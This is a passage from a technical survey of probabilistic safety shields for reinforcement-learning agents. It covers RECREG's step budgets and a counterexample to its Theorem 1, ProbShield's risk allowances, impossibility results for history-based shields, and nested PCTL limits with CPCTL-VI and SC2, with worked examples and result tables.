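Another approach divides the whole-run limit p into budgets ε_0, ε_1, ε_2 and so on, one for each step, whose sum is at most p. Goodall and Belardinelli use such budgets in RECREG. Let b(s) be the probability that a run from s ever becomes unsafe if the backup policy chooses every action. Let b(s, a) be the same probability if the first action is a and the backup policy chooses the rest. At step t the shield allows the task policy's action a only if

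b(s, a) < ε_t.

Otherwise the backup policy acts. The check therefore simulates the backup policy, which would have to rescue the agent, whereas the authors' earlier shield simulated the task policy.

RECREG trains both policies together. The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of a violation. Its costs are not discounted until a violation occurs, so an accident at step 300 counts as much as one at step 3. The task policy learns to maximise reward, and each action the shield rejects is given a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, a rejected action is therefore never valued above an allowed one. Without this correction, the task policy might keep proposing a rewarding but dangerous action that the shield always replaces.

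How the shield finds b(s, a) depends on what the designer knows:

| Mode | Knowledge of the transition probabilities | How the shield finds the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | complete | calculates it before training |
| Model-based | estimates from counted transitions | calculates or samples it in the estimated model |
| Model-free | none | learns a table of risks directly from experience |

The model-free mode applies the backward recursion to risk, using experience instead of known probabilities. It learns a separate table for each number of remaining steps. Both learning modes look only a finite number of steps ahead, so they rely on danger appearing within that time.

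Goodall and Belardinelli state three theorems about RECREG:

- **Theorem 1:** if the backup policy's risk is below p from every start state and the budgets add up to at most p, the shielded agent's risk is at most p.
- **Theorem 2:** the model-based mode gives the same guarantee with a stated confidence, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- **Theorem 3:** in all three modes, the task policy converges to the best policy that the step budgets allow, and the final agent satisfies the whole-run limit.

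Theorems 2 and 3 are difficult to use in practice because the learning proofs require the agent to try every action in every state, many times or even infinitely often, including the actions that the shield is supposed to block. An agent that learns in a simulator can do this without harm. On a real machine, every mode except the exact one would have to get the required data from dangerous trials.

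### A counterexample to Theorem 1

The safety claims of all three theorems depend on Theorem 1, which is false as stated. A model with two decisions is a counterexample. Let p = 0.1.

| State | Action | Policy that chooses it | Probability of an accident | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | cross | backup | 0.09 | s1 |
| s1 | rush | task | 0.05 | safe end |
| s1 | wait | backup | 0 | safe end |

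The budgets are ε_0 = 0.04 and ε_1 = 0.06, with zero for all later steps, so they add up to exactly 0.1. The backup policy crosses and then waits, with a total risk of 0.09. This is below p, so the model meets every condition of the theorem. The run then goes as follows:

1. In s0, "cross" is the only action. Its risk of 0.09 is above the budget of 0.04, so the task policy may not choose it. The backup policy takes over and chooses it anyway.
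2. In s1, the task policy proposes "rush". If the agent rushes, its risk from there is 0.05, which is below the budget of 0.06, so the shield allows it.

The risk of the run is

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05 = 0.1355,

more than a third above the limit.

The proof in the appendix splits the run at the last step where the task policy acts. It correctly bounds the risk from that step on by the step's budget. It then bounds the risk of an accident before that step by the sum of the earlier steps' budgets. This requires the risk at every earlier step to be below that step's budget, but the shield ensures this only when it accepts an action from the task policy. When the backup policy acts, the risk can exceed the budget, as it does in s0, where the risk is 0.09 and the budget is 0.04.

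No further assumption in the appendix excludes this case. Danger shows within one step, so the finite-detection assumption holds too. A better backup policy would not help, because "cross" is the only action in s0 and "wait" has no risk.

### A bound that always holds

The correct bound adds the backup policy's own risk to the budgets:

risk of the run ≤ b(s0) + ε_0 + ε_1 + ε_2 + …

We derive it by following the value of b along the run. Let s_t be the state at step t. We set b = 1 in every unsafe state, and once the run enters one, b stays at 1.

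1. If the backup policy acts in s_t, the expected value of b in the next state is exactly b(s_t), because b already describes what happens under that policy.
2. If the shield accepts the task policy's action a, the expected value of b in the next state is b(s_t, a), which is below ε_t.
3. In both cases, the expected value of b in the next state is at most b(s_t) + ε_t.
4. Adding this up over n steps shows that the expected value of b(s_n) is at most b(s0) + ε_0 + … + ε_{n−1}.
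5. Since b is 1 in every unsafe state and never negative, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most the expected value of b(s_n).

The bound holds for every n and therefore for the whole run. It applies to any task policy and doesn't require the best backup policy. In the counterexample it gives 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, while the actual risk is 0.1355.

A slightly tighter version follows from the probability of staying safe under the backup policy, 1 − b. At each step, the expected value of 1 − b falls by at most a factor of 1 − ε_t, so

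risk of the run ≤ 1 − (1 − b(s0)) × (1 − ε_0) × (1 − ε_1) × …

For the counterexample this gives 0.179. It also shows how wrong Theorem 1 can be. Under the theorem's conditions, the risk is always below 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.19 for p = 0.1. The risk can come as close to 0.19 as we like if "cross" and "rush" each have a risk just below 0.1 and we assign the whole budget to step 1.

The theorem holds if the budgets add up to at most p − b(s0), using the largest b(s0) if there are several start states. In the counterexample, this leaves a total budget of 0.01 for all steps, so the shield blocks "rush" and the risk of the run is 0.09.

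The original condition is enough if the backup policy has no risk from the start state, since b(s0) is then zero. It is also enough if the shield accepts the task policy's first action. The expected value of b after that action is below the first budget, ε_0, so ε_0 replaces b(s0) in the sum. The risk can exceed the limit only when the backup policy acts first and b(s0) is above zero.

### Uniform, decreasing and residual budgets

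The bound depends on the sum of the budgets, but the way they are spread over the run determines which actions the agent can take. The simplest choice is a uniform budget of p/T for a run with T steps. For runs of unknown or infinite length, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a decreasing series,

ε_t = 6p / (π² (t + 1)²),

where π is the number 3.14159…, not a policy. The infinite sum of 1/(t + 1)² is π²/6, so these budgets add up to exactly p.

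A residual budget starts at p and shrinks only when the agent takes a risk. An obvious way to update it would be to subtract b(s, a) after each action. As Goodall and Belardinelli note, this counts future danger repeatedly, because the same accident contributes to b at every step before it happens. They subtract only the immediate risk r_t, the probability of an accident at the next step, and then adjust for the fact that the agent has survived:

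ε_{t+1} = (ε_t − r_t) / (1 − r_t).

To compare the three, suppose p = 0.1, a run has 100 steps, and the backup policy has no risk in any safe state. One kind of action has an immediate risk of 0.03 and another has 0.0009.

| Budget | At step 0 | At step 9 | At step 99 | When risk 0.03 is allowed | When risk 0.0009 is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | never | at every step |
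| Decreasing | 0.061 | 0.00061 | 0.0000061 | only at step 0 | at the first 8 steps |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.1 minus risk taken | 0.1 minus risk taken | at any 3 steps | at every step |

The last two columns consider each kind of action separately, and "0.1 minus risk taken" leaves out the adjustment for survival. A uniform budget suits an agent that takes many tiny risks, but it rules out a single larger one even if the agent has taken no risk before. The decreasing series puts 92% of the budget into the first seven steps, which makes sense only if the agent needs to take its larger risks early. The residual budget is the most flexible. If the agent uses it for three actions that each have a risk of 0.03, the total risk is 1 − 0.97³ = 0.087, and the remaining budget of about 0.014 is too small for a fourth.

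Uniform budgets also work badly when some danger is unavoidable. Suppose a robot must end its run by crossing a bridge, which carries a risk of 0.02. Then b(s, a) is at least 0.02 for every earlier action, far above the budget of 0.001. The shield therefore rejects all of the task policy's actions until the robot has crossed the bridge, even those that add no danger.

The derivation of the bound requires only that b(s, a) is at most b(s) + ε_t, so a shield could avoid this problem by applying the budget to an action's additional risk instead of its total risk. An action that leaves the danger at the bridge unchanged would add no risk and so would pass. The bound stays the same, so the budgets may still add up to at most p − b(s0), which is 0.08 here.

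Theorem 1 does not cover residual budgets, because they start at p and their sum exceeds p if any later budget is above zero. They still handle the counterexample correctly. After "cross", the remaining budget is (0.1 − 0.09)/0.91 ≈ 0.011, so the shield blocks "rush". But they can fail when an action leads to states with different levels of danger.

Suppose the only action in s0 leads to x or y with equal probability and no immediate risk. From x, an accident follows with probability 0.18, whatever the agent does. In y, the backup policy has no risk, but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.09. The backup policy's risk from s0 is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, which is below p = 0.1. Since the first step carries no immediate risk, the residual budget is still 0.1 in both x and y. The shield therefore allows the action in y, and the risk of the run is

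0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135.

The danger in x already uses up nearly the whole limit, but a run that reaches y still gets the full budget. To prevent this, a shield would have to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states, as ProbShield does.

### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG in environments small enough for the agent to store a value for every state and action. In Media Streaming, the agent must go 40 steps without letting a data buffer run empty. In Bridge Crossing, it must cross a slippery grid without stepping into lava. Colour World also has a safety limit, and Mini Pacman has one ghost, one piece of food and 8,124 states. The table compares the two learning modes with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that limits expected cost. Each entry gives the share of safe episodes, then the average return. The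 averages cover the last 100 training episodes in each of ten runs.

| Environment | Required safety | Model-free | Model-based | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | 0.961; −21.7 | 0.985; −22.9 | 0.957; −23.2 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 0.998; 0.998 | 0.998; 0.997 | 0.982; 0 |
| Colour World | 0.95 | 0.996; 0.911 | 0.980; 0.706 | 0.969; 1 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.894; 0.912 | 0.984; 0.063 | 0.973; 0.485 |

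RECREG does best in Bridge Crossing, where CPO stays safe but never reaches the goal. In Colour World, CPO meets the limit and gets a higher return than RECREG. In Mini Pacman, agents do worse when they don't know the model. The model-free agent meets the ghost in 10.6% of episodes, although the limit is 1%, while the model-based agent is almost safe enough but rarely gets the food. In the exact mode, RECREG achieves a safety of 0.997 and a return of 0.995 in the same game, so the budget rule doesn't prevent good play there.

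Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that RECREG matches the required safety in almost all cases. How far this is true depends partly on which requirement applies to three tests on a larger grid. Their results tables give 0.99, but their description of the environment gives 0.975. The model-free mode reached between 0.978 and 0.980 in these tests, which satisfies only the lower requirement.

Media Streaming also does not meet the conditions of Theorem 3, because its rewards are negative. A rejected action with value zero then ranks above an allowed action with negative value. Adding a constant to every reward would fix this in a task whose episodes all have the same length.

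In Mini Pacman, the exact and model-free modes process about 2,600 steps per second. The model-based mode processes about 250 if it calculates the risk exactly in its estimated model, and 27 if it samples 10,000 paths for each check.

### Budgets in Seaquest

For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with the world model DreamerV3. At each step, the shield simulates 512 futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the backup policy. The table gives averages over five runs for the rule about surfacing with a diver and the rule with the 30-step deadline. Violation rates are in units of 0.0001.

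| Method | Return, surfacing rule | Violation rate, surfacing rule | Return, deadline rule | Violation rate, deadline rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without a shield | 2,440 | 5.30 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty | 706 | 9.83 | 580 | 1.86 |
| Approximate model-based shielding | 2,350 | 4.20 | 2,480 | 2.00 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.43 | 2,700 | 2.52 |

RECREG has the highest return under both rules, but the evidence that it improves on the earlier shield is weak. The standard errors of the returns are between about 330 and 480, and RECREG's violation rates are slightly higher. Under the deadline rule, both shields prevent most violations without reducing the return. Under the surfacing rule, a good player already avoids most violations, so the shields have less effect. In the Safety Gym driving tasks, the two shields perform almost identically.

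These results do not guarantee a risk limit for a whole run. The shield used a constant budget of 0.01 per step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the budgets can add up to 270, which is more than any probability can be. The check also leaves no margin for estimation errors. Applying the theory would mean subtracting an error of 0.01 from the budget of 0.01, leaving zero, so the shield could accept an action only if all 512 futures were safe. Estimating the risk to within 0.01 with 99% confidence would again take 26,492 futures.

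A uniform budget for p = 0.1 would allow a risk of about 0.0000037 per step. Simulating 512 futures is not enough to measure a risk this small, because a single unsafe future changes the estimate by 0.002. Even with a perfect world model, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is within this budget would take about 809,000 simulated futures without a violation before each action.

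## Tracking the remaining risk along the history

A shield that lets the agent use all the risk a whole-run limit allows has to keep track of what the agent has already done. In the model with two decisions, for example, a limit of 0.2 allows one risky choice but not two.

The history of a run is not always enough to decide whether an action is acceptable. A policy's risk is an average over all the paths it could produce, so the answer can also depend on what the policy would have done on other paths.

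### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function. It receives the history and the agent's proposed choice, which may be randomised, and returns the choice to carry out. The history includes the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions, but the shield does not know the rest of the policy. Ideally, a shield would give two guarantees:

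- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the risk of the shielded run is at most p.
- Strong permissiveness: if the agent's policy already meets the limit, the shield never changes a choice.

For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield gives both. For p = 0.5, the only action in s0 leads to x or y with probability 0.5 each. In either state, the agent can "stop", which leads to a safe goal, or "go", which leads to the unsafe state u.

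| Choice in x | Choice in y | Risk | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| go | stop | 0.5 | yes |
| stop | go | 0.5 | yes |
| go | go | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit. It must then allow "go" in x, because of the second policy, and in y, because of the third. The history and proposed choice under the fourth policy are the same in x as under the second policy, and the same in y as under the third, so the shield allows "go" in both states. It therefore leaves the fourth policy unchanged, and that policy's risk is 1.

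The example adapts easily to other risk limits p. If p is below 0.5, s0 leads to x and to y with probability p each, and otherwise to the goal. If p is above 0.5, s0 leads to x and to y with probability 1 − p each, and otherwise to u. In both cases, choosing "go" in just one of x and y gives a risk of exactly p, and choosing it in both exceeds the limit.

The proof depends on the shield having no access to the policy. A program given the whole policy in advance could calculate the policy's risk and interfere only when necessary. This is hard to arrange for an agent that is still learning, because its policy keeps changing.

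If the limit is 0 and some policy has no risk from s0, the classical shield gives both guarantees. It allows only actions that keep the lowest achievable risk at zero. Any other action makes an accident possible on that branch, and caution on other branches cannot bring the average back to zero, so the shield can check each branch separately.

### Carrying a risk allowance in the state

ProbShield, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, asks the agent for more information. It adds a number q to each state, the highest risk that the agent may still take from there. A run starts in (s0, p). At each step, the agent chooses a distribution d over the available actions and also an allowance α(s′) for each possible next state s′. The choice must meet two conditions:

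sum over a and s′ of d(a) × P(s, a, s′) × α(s′) ≤ q,

α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

Here β(s′) is the lowest achievable whole-run risk from s′, or a sound upper bound on it. The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has, and the second prevents it from setting an allowance that no policy can meet. In an unsafe state β is 1, so the allowance there must be 1.

For the robot with two routes, let p = 0.03. The values of β are 0 at g, 0.01 at s0 and c, and 1 at b1, b2 and u.

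| State and allowance | Choice | Allowances for the next states | Weighted sum | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s0, 0.03) | short | g 0, b1 1 | 0.05 | no |
| (s0, 0.03) | long | c 0.03 | 0.03 | yes |
| (s0, 0.03) | short or long, 0.5 each | g 0, b1 1, c 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03 | yes |
| (c, 0.03) | go | g 0.0202, u 1 | 0.03 | yes |

The robot is not allowed to take the short route every time, but it may do so half the time if it gives the corridor the smallest possible allowance. The total risk is then exactly 0.03. If the short route earned more reward, this mixture would be the best policy within the limit. If the robot takes the short route and lands on the belt, its allowance rises from 0.03 to 1, but the allowance of 0 at the goal offsets this.

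Dividing the allowance also solves the problem that residual budgets had with branches. In the earlier example with p = 0.1, a run enters x or y with equal probability, and x carries an unavoidable risk of 0.18. The agent must give x an allowance of at least 0.18, so y gets at most 0.02. In y, the agent can no longer simply take the action with a risk of 0.09.

By the safety theorem, every memoryless policy on the enlarged model has a risk of at most p. The reasoning is the same as for the bound on step budgets, except that the expected allowance never rises above p. The bound doesn't depend on how well the policy is trained, so it also holds during training. In the original model, the policy uses memory because its choice depends on q.

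With the exact values of β, the best policy on the enlarged model also achieves the highest discounted reward of all policies that meet the limit, including those that randomise and use the whole history. If upper bounds replace the exact values, the reward approaches this optimum as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. If no policy does, even a small overestimate of β(s0) could exceed p, leaving the agent no permitted choice at the start. The theorem concerns the best policy, which a learning algorithm may fail to find.

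ProbShield does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it is not a shield in the sense of Heck and colleagues. In their example, the agent must declare how it will divide its risk allowance between x and y before it knows which one it will reach. It can give 1 to x and 0 to y, which lets it "go" only in x. It can also do the reverse, or give each 0.5 and "go" half the time in each. Every policy that meets the limit remains available.

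Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined ProbShield with the learning algorithm PPO and tested it in six small environments, with permitted risks between 0.001 and 0.05. In their version of Media Streaming, an empty buffer reduces the reward, and the agent becomes unsafe if it uses the fast setting more than 20 times in 40 steps. The largest environment was a Pac-Man maze with over 100,000 states, even after they left the coins out of the safety model.

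The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training. In the four grid worlds they reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1. They learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially in the two bridge-crossing tasks, where the direct route leads past lava and the agent has to find a detour.

ProbShield also earned more reward than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. This comparison favours ProbShield, which is given the transition probabilities relevant to safety, while the other two have to learn from violations. The permitted risks were also very small. With a higher limit of 0.5, CPO came close to the best policy in two of the simpler environments, though it took longer.

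### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

A shield that receives only the history and the proposed choice must be built on an assumption about behaviour on the branches the run did not take. Heck and colleagues construct one shield by assuming the safest possible behaviour there and another by assuming the most dangerous.

Let lo(s) be the lowest whole-run risk from s, written β(s) above, and hi(s) the highest. Let lo(s, d) and hi(s, d) be the same values if the agent first makes the choice d. For a history through the states s_0, …, s_t with choices d_0, …, d_t, let w_k be the probability that the run follows this path as far as s_k. Then

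incurred risk = sum over k of w_k × (lo(s_k, d_k) − lo(s_k)),

incurred safety = sum over k of w_k × (hi(s_k) − hi(s_k, d_k)).

Incurred risk measures how much the observed choices have raised the lowest possible risk, and incurred safety measures how much they have lowered the highest. Each choice is weighted by the probability of its branch, so a reckless choice on a branch that occurs in 1% of runs can add at most 0.01 to the total.

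The optimistic shield accepts a choice if the incurred risk is at most p − lo(s0). The pessimistic shield accepts it if the incurred safety is at least hi(s0) − p. Otherwise, each shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

In the model with two decisions, each risky action has an accident probability of 0.1, and a further risk of 0.1 follows in s2.

| State | lo | hi |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
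| s1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| s2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a limit of 0.2, the incurred risk may be at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the incurred safety must be at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. Suppose the agent tosses a coin in s0 to choose between the risky and the careful action:

incurred risk = 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045,

incurred safety = 0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405.

The optimistic shield accepts the coin toss and the pessimistic shield rejects it.

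Suppose the same agent now always proposes the risky action in s1. If the coin came up "risky" and the agent survived, its path has probability 0.45. The second choice then adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405, for an incurred risk of 0.0855. If the coin came up "careful", the second choice adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the optimistic shield accepts everything. But the policy's risk is 0.2305. This exceeds the minimum by 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305, and each history contains only two of these three terms.

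The pessimistic shield, by contrast, is too strict. An agent that takes the risky action in s0 and the careful one in s1 has a total risk of 0.19, which is within the limit. The shield still blocks the first action, because the incurred safety at that point is zero and the agent might take another risk later.

Each shield gives one of the two strong guarantees and a weaker form of the other:

| Shield | Full guarantee | Weaker guarantee |
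|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | It never changes a policy that meets the limit | On every single history, the choices it lets through fit some policy that meets the limit |
| Pessimistic | Every shielded policy meets the limit | It intervenes only if the choices so far fit some policy that breaks the limit |

The pessimistic and optimistic shields both need little computation, since the program only updates a running total. In the researchers' tests, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as the classical one, and the optimistic shield offered no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

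### Building a shield from logged choices

In the example with x and y, the pessimistic shield blocks "go" in both states, although a shield that allows "go" only in x also meets the limit for every policy. Heck and colleagues call this second shield saturated because making it more permissive would break the limit. Allowing "go" only in y also gives a saturated shield, as does allowing it with probability at most r in x and at most 1 − r in y, for any r between 0 and 1.

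Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but the general proof does not provide a way to calculate one. They therefore build shields step by step from a log of histories and the choices an agent proposed after them:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next logged pair of a history and a choice, and add it provisionally, together with the earlier choices that lead to it.
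3. Calculate the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield allows. At each stored history, use the riskiest allowed choice. After any other history, use the lowest possible risk.
4. Keep the new pair if the result at s0 is at most p. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the log contains "go" in x and then "go" in y. Allowing the first pair gives a worst case of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the shield keeps it. Adding the second would raise the worst case to 1, so the shield discards it. In the reverse order, the shield would allow "go" only in y. The order matters in practice because a useless risk early in the log can leave too little allowed risk for a valuable one later.

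Every shield built this way meets the limit. For any finite log, there is a saturated shield that makes the same decision on every logged pair. Discarded pairs never need rechecking, because adding more pairs cannot lower the worst-case risk.

The log can grow while the agent is running. The shield stays fixed during each episode, and the program adds the episode's proposals to the log afterwards. Each new risky choice is therefore unavailable the first time the agent proposes it. Updating the shield within the episode would avoid this delay, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

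The example with x and y shows why. If the run reaches x and the agent proposes "go", the updated shield has a worst-case risk of 0.5 and permits the action. If the run reaches y instead, the same starting shield has no record of "go" in x. It adds "go" in y, which also gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, and permits the action. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but which one the agent gets depends on the random branch, and the agent reaches u in either case. Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the run branches.

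#### How much the constructed shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on the same four models and with the same three agents as the δ-shields. The table shows the results for the greedy agent, which ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each entry gives the risk, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed in the first 50 steps.

| Model | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built online | Built from a log | Log, without memory |
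|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 15 states | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% | 0.125; 97% | 0.125; 74% |
| Battery, 797 states | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% | 0.155; 92% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
| Larger drone model, 87,000 states | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

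The shields with memory make good use of the risk limit. In both drone models, the shield built from a log reaches a risk of exactly 0.2 and allows several times as many choices as the classical shield. In the larger model, the additive δ-shield allows even more choices and stays within the limit, although it does not guarantee this.

The last column comes from a shield that stores states instead of histories. This shield needs less data because one logged choice applies to every visit to a state, but it usually has to be much stricter.

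A log also covers only what the agent has done. Each shield used a million steps, although about 40,000 worked nearly as well in most cases. In the smaller drone model, a cautious agent had a risk of only 0.014 without a shield, yet the logged shield blocked 14.5% of its choices under the limit of 0.2. For an agent that moved at random, the shield allowed no more than the classical one, probably because such an agent seldom repeats a history. The memoryless version allowed 81% of the random agent's choices, compared with 72%.

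The extra computation was moderate. In the smaller drone model, the online shield handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the classical one, and no shield needed more than 500 MB of additional memory.

### A probability limit on states inside a limit on paths

A limit on the total risk of a run does not restrict how high the remaining risk can rise during runs that end safely. Suppose a robot enters a damaged state with probability 0.2 and has an accident in half of those cases, so its total risk is 0.1. This meets a limit of 0.1, but an operator might still want a human to take over whenever the remaining risk reaches 0.5, and might want to limit how often that happens.

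PCTL can express this by placing one probability operator inside another:

P≥0.9(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe)).

The inner part is true in a state if the run stays safe from there with probability at least 0.6. The whole formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the run visits only such states. The robot above fails because 20% of its runs enter a state from which the probability of staying safe is only 0.5. The formula also limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to 0.1, since an unsafe state never satisfies the inner part.

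Minimising the total risk does not solve this problem. The following model is simplified from an example in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025). Both probability bounds are 7/12, and from state m the agent survives with probability 1/2.

| Action in s0 | Next state, with probability | Probability of staying safe | Probability of visiting only states with safety of at least 7/12 |
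|---|---|---|---|
| A | g 1/2, m 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | g 2/3, u 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Action B causes more accidents overall than action A, but only B satisfies the nested condition, because its accidents happen immediately, without a warning state in between. This may be a reason to choose the formula carefully.

Ohlmann and colleagues use Safe PCTL, the part of PCTL that permits negation only before labels and replaces U with the weak until, W. The formula Φ1 W Φ2 means that Φ1 holds until Φ2 does, or for ever if Φ2 never does. They report that nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide, for every Safe PCTL formula, if some policy with memory and randomisation satisfies it.

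They therefore define a smaller language, Continuing PCTL (CPCTL). It leaves out "or" and X, and requires Φ1 to still be true when Φ2 becomes true. CPCTL can combine several risk limits and nest probability operators to any depth. Some of its formulas have no equivalent without nesting.

### From local promises to the whole formula

As in ProbShield, the agent carries extra numbers in its state, but here it needs one for each subformula. For every state formula it carries a bit μ, and when μ is 1 the agent commits to the formula being true. For every path formula it carries a number ν and commits to the formula holding with at least that probability. Two kinds of local rule keep these commitments consistent.

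In a given state, the agent may promise a label only if the state has that label. It may promise "Φ1 and Φ2" only if it promises both parts, and it may promise P≥q(φ) only if ν for φ is at least q.

Between a state and its successors, the rule for G Φ is

ν ≤ μ × (the weighted average of ν over the next states).

If Φ is not promised here, μ is 0, and therefore so is ν. Otherwise, the promise can't exceed the average of the promises that follow. For the weak until, ν may also be 1 once the agent promises both Φ1 and Φ2.

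Action A in the example fails these rules. In m, the inner promise can be at most 1/2, which is below 7/12, so the inner formula gets the bit 0 and the outer promise in m is 0. The outer promise in s0 is therefore at most 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, but the formula requires 7/12. With action B, the outer promise in s0 is 2/3, which meets this requirement.

Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if a policy follows the local rules in every state it can reach, all its promises are true. For the weak until, they show by induction on k that ν is at most the probability that the path formula has not been violated after k steps. Letting k tend to infinity extends this bound to the whole run, because any violation shows up after finitely many steps.

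The same kind of rule would not work for a promise to reach a goal. An agent in a loop could promise to reach the goal with probability 1, justify that promise by making the same one at the next step, and never arrive. By contrast, an agent that loops forever through safe states keeps its promise to stay safe.

The CPCTL-VI algorithm searches for a policy by starting from states where the agent can avoid all forbidden labels forever with certainty, which is enough to satisfy every nested condition. It then works backwards, collecting combinations of promises that the agent can keep. If some policy satisfies the formula with every probability bound slightly raised, the algorithm finds a suitable policy after finitely many rounds.

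One experiment used a grid in which a central wall separates two corridors. The ground is very slippery near the left edge and moderately slippery on the right. The policy that best satisfied the nested formula took the right-hand corridor. The average risk was higher there than in the left-hand corridor, but the robot was less likely to enter a state with poor prospects.

#### Learning under nested limits with SC2

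CPCTL-VI finds a policy that satisfies the formula but ignores reward. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli add a reward and let an agent learn within the local rules. SC2 first calculates which promises the agent can keep from each state. The agent then learns in an enlarged model, where each choice consists of a distribution over actions and a set of promises for the next states.

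A neural network often outputs a choice that breaks the rules. SC2 mixes that choice with one known to be permitted, giving the permitted choice enough weight to satisfy every inequality. For the robot with two routes and a limit of 0.03, SC2 could turn "always short" into an even mixture of "short" and "long".

The paper proves that every policy used during training satisfies the formula and that the best policy in the enlarged model has the highest reward of all policies that satisfy it. The proofs need a correction to one definition. Promises from the calculated set must be able to support each promise in that set at the next step. The printed condition reverses the inclusion, so it would also accept the set of all promises, including a promise of safety in an unsafe state.

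The experiments used the nested formula above, with an outer bound of 0.5 or 0.9, in Media Streaming, a grid with bombs and two Pac-Man mazes. The larger maze again had over 100,000 states. Even with an outer bound of 0.5, the total risk must stay below 0.5, because the start state itself must satisfy the inner bound of 0.6. The results, which are learning curves for the reward averaged over three runs (five for Pac-Man), show that an agent can learn under such conditions in models of this size. The evidence that the agent satisfies the formula is the proof, not measured violations, so it depends on correct transition probabilities.

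### RECREG and ProbShield on the same models

Four of the small models already discussed are simple enough to compare ProbShield exactly with RECREG, the step-budget method of Goodall and Belardinelli. The table assumes that RECREG is given all the probabilities and that the agent takes every risk it can.

| Model | Limit | RECREG's budgets | Risk with RECREG | Risk with ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
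| "Cross", then "rush" or "wait" | 0.1 | 0.04, then 0.06 | 0.1355 | 0.1 |
| Branches with risks of 0.18 and 0.09 | 0.1 | residual | 0.135 | 0.1 |
| Two decisions, then an unavoidable danger | 0.2 | uniform, 0.067 per step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 steps that end with a bridge | 0.1 | uniform, 0.001 per step | 0.02 | up to 0.1 |

RECREG exceeds the limit in the first two models and leaves much of it unused in the other two. Other budgets would help in some cases. For example, a residual budget would allow one risky choice in the third model, for a risk of 0.19. ProbShield needs no such tuning, because the agent learns how to divide the allowed risk.

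ProbShield, however, has no equivalent of RECREG's two learning modes. Its agent also has to learn a more complicated policy, because it chooses an allowance for every possible next state.

Measured safety rates are a poor way to detect differences of this kind. Suppose a shield guarantees a safety probability of 0.96, the level required in Goodall and Belardinelli's Media Streaming task, and the agent stays safe in 951 of 1,000 independent test episodes. The measured rate of 0.951 is below the requirement but does not refute the guarantee, because a rate this low or lower would occur in about 9% of such tests if the true probability were exactly 0.96.

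The result does not confirm the guarantee either, because a true value of 0.95 would fit the data even better. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 32,700 episodes are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.009 with 99% confidence. If the observed rate were still 0.951 after that many episodes, the likely cause would be an error in the program, the transition probabilities or the proof.
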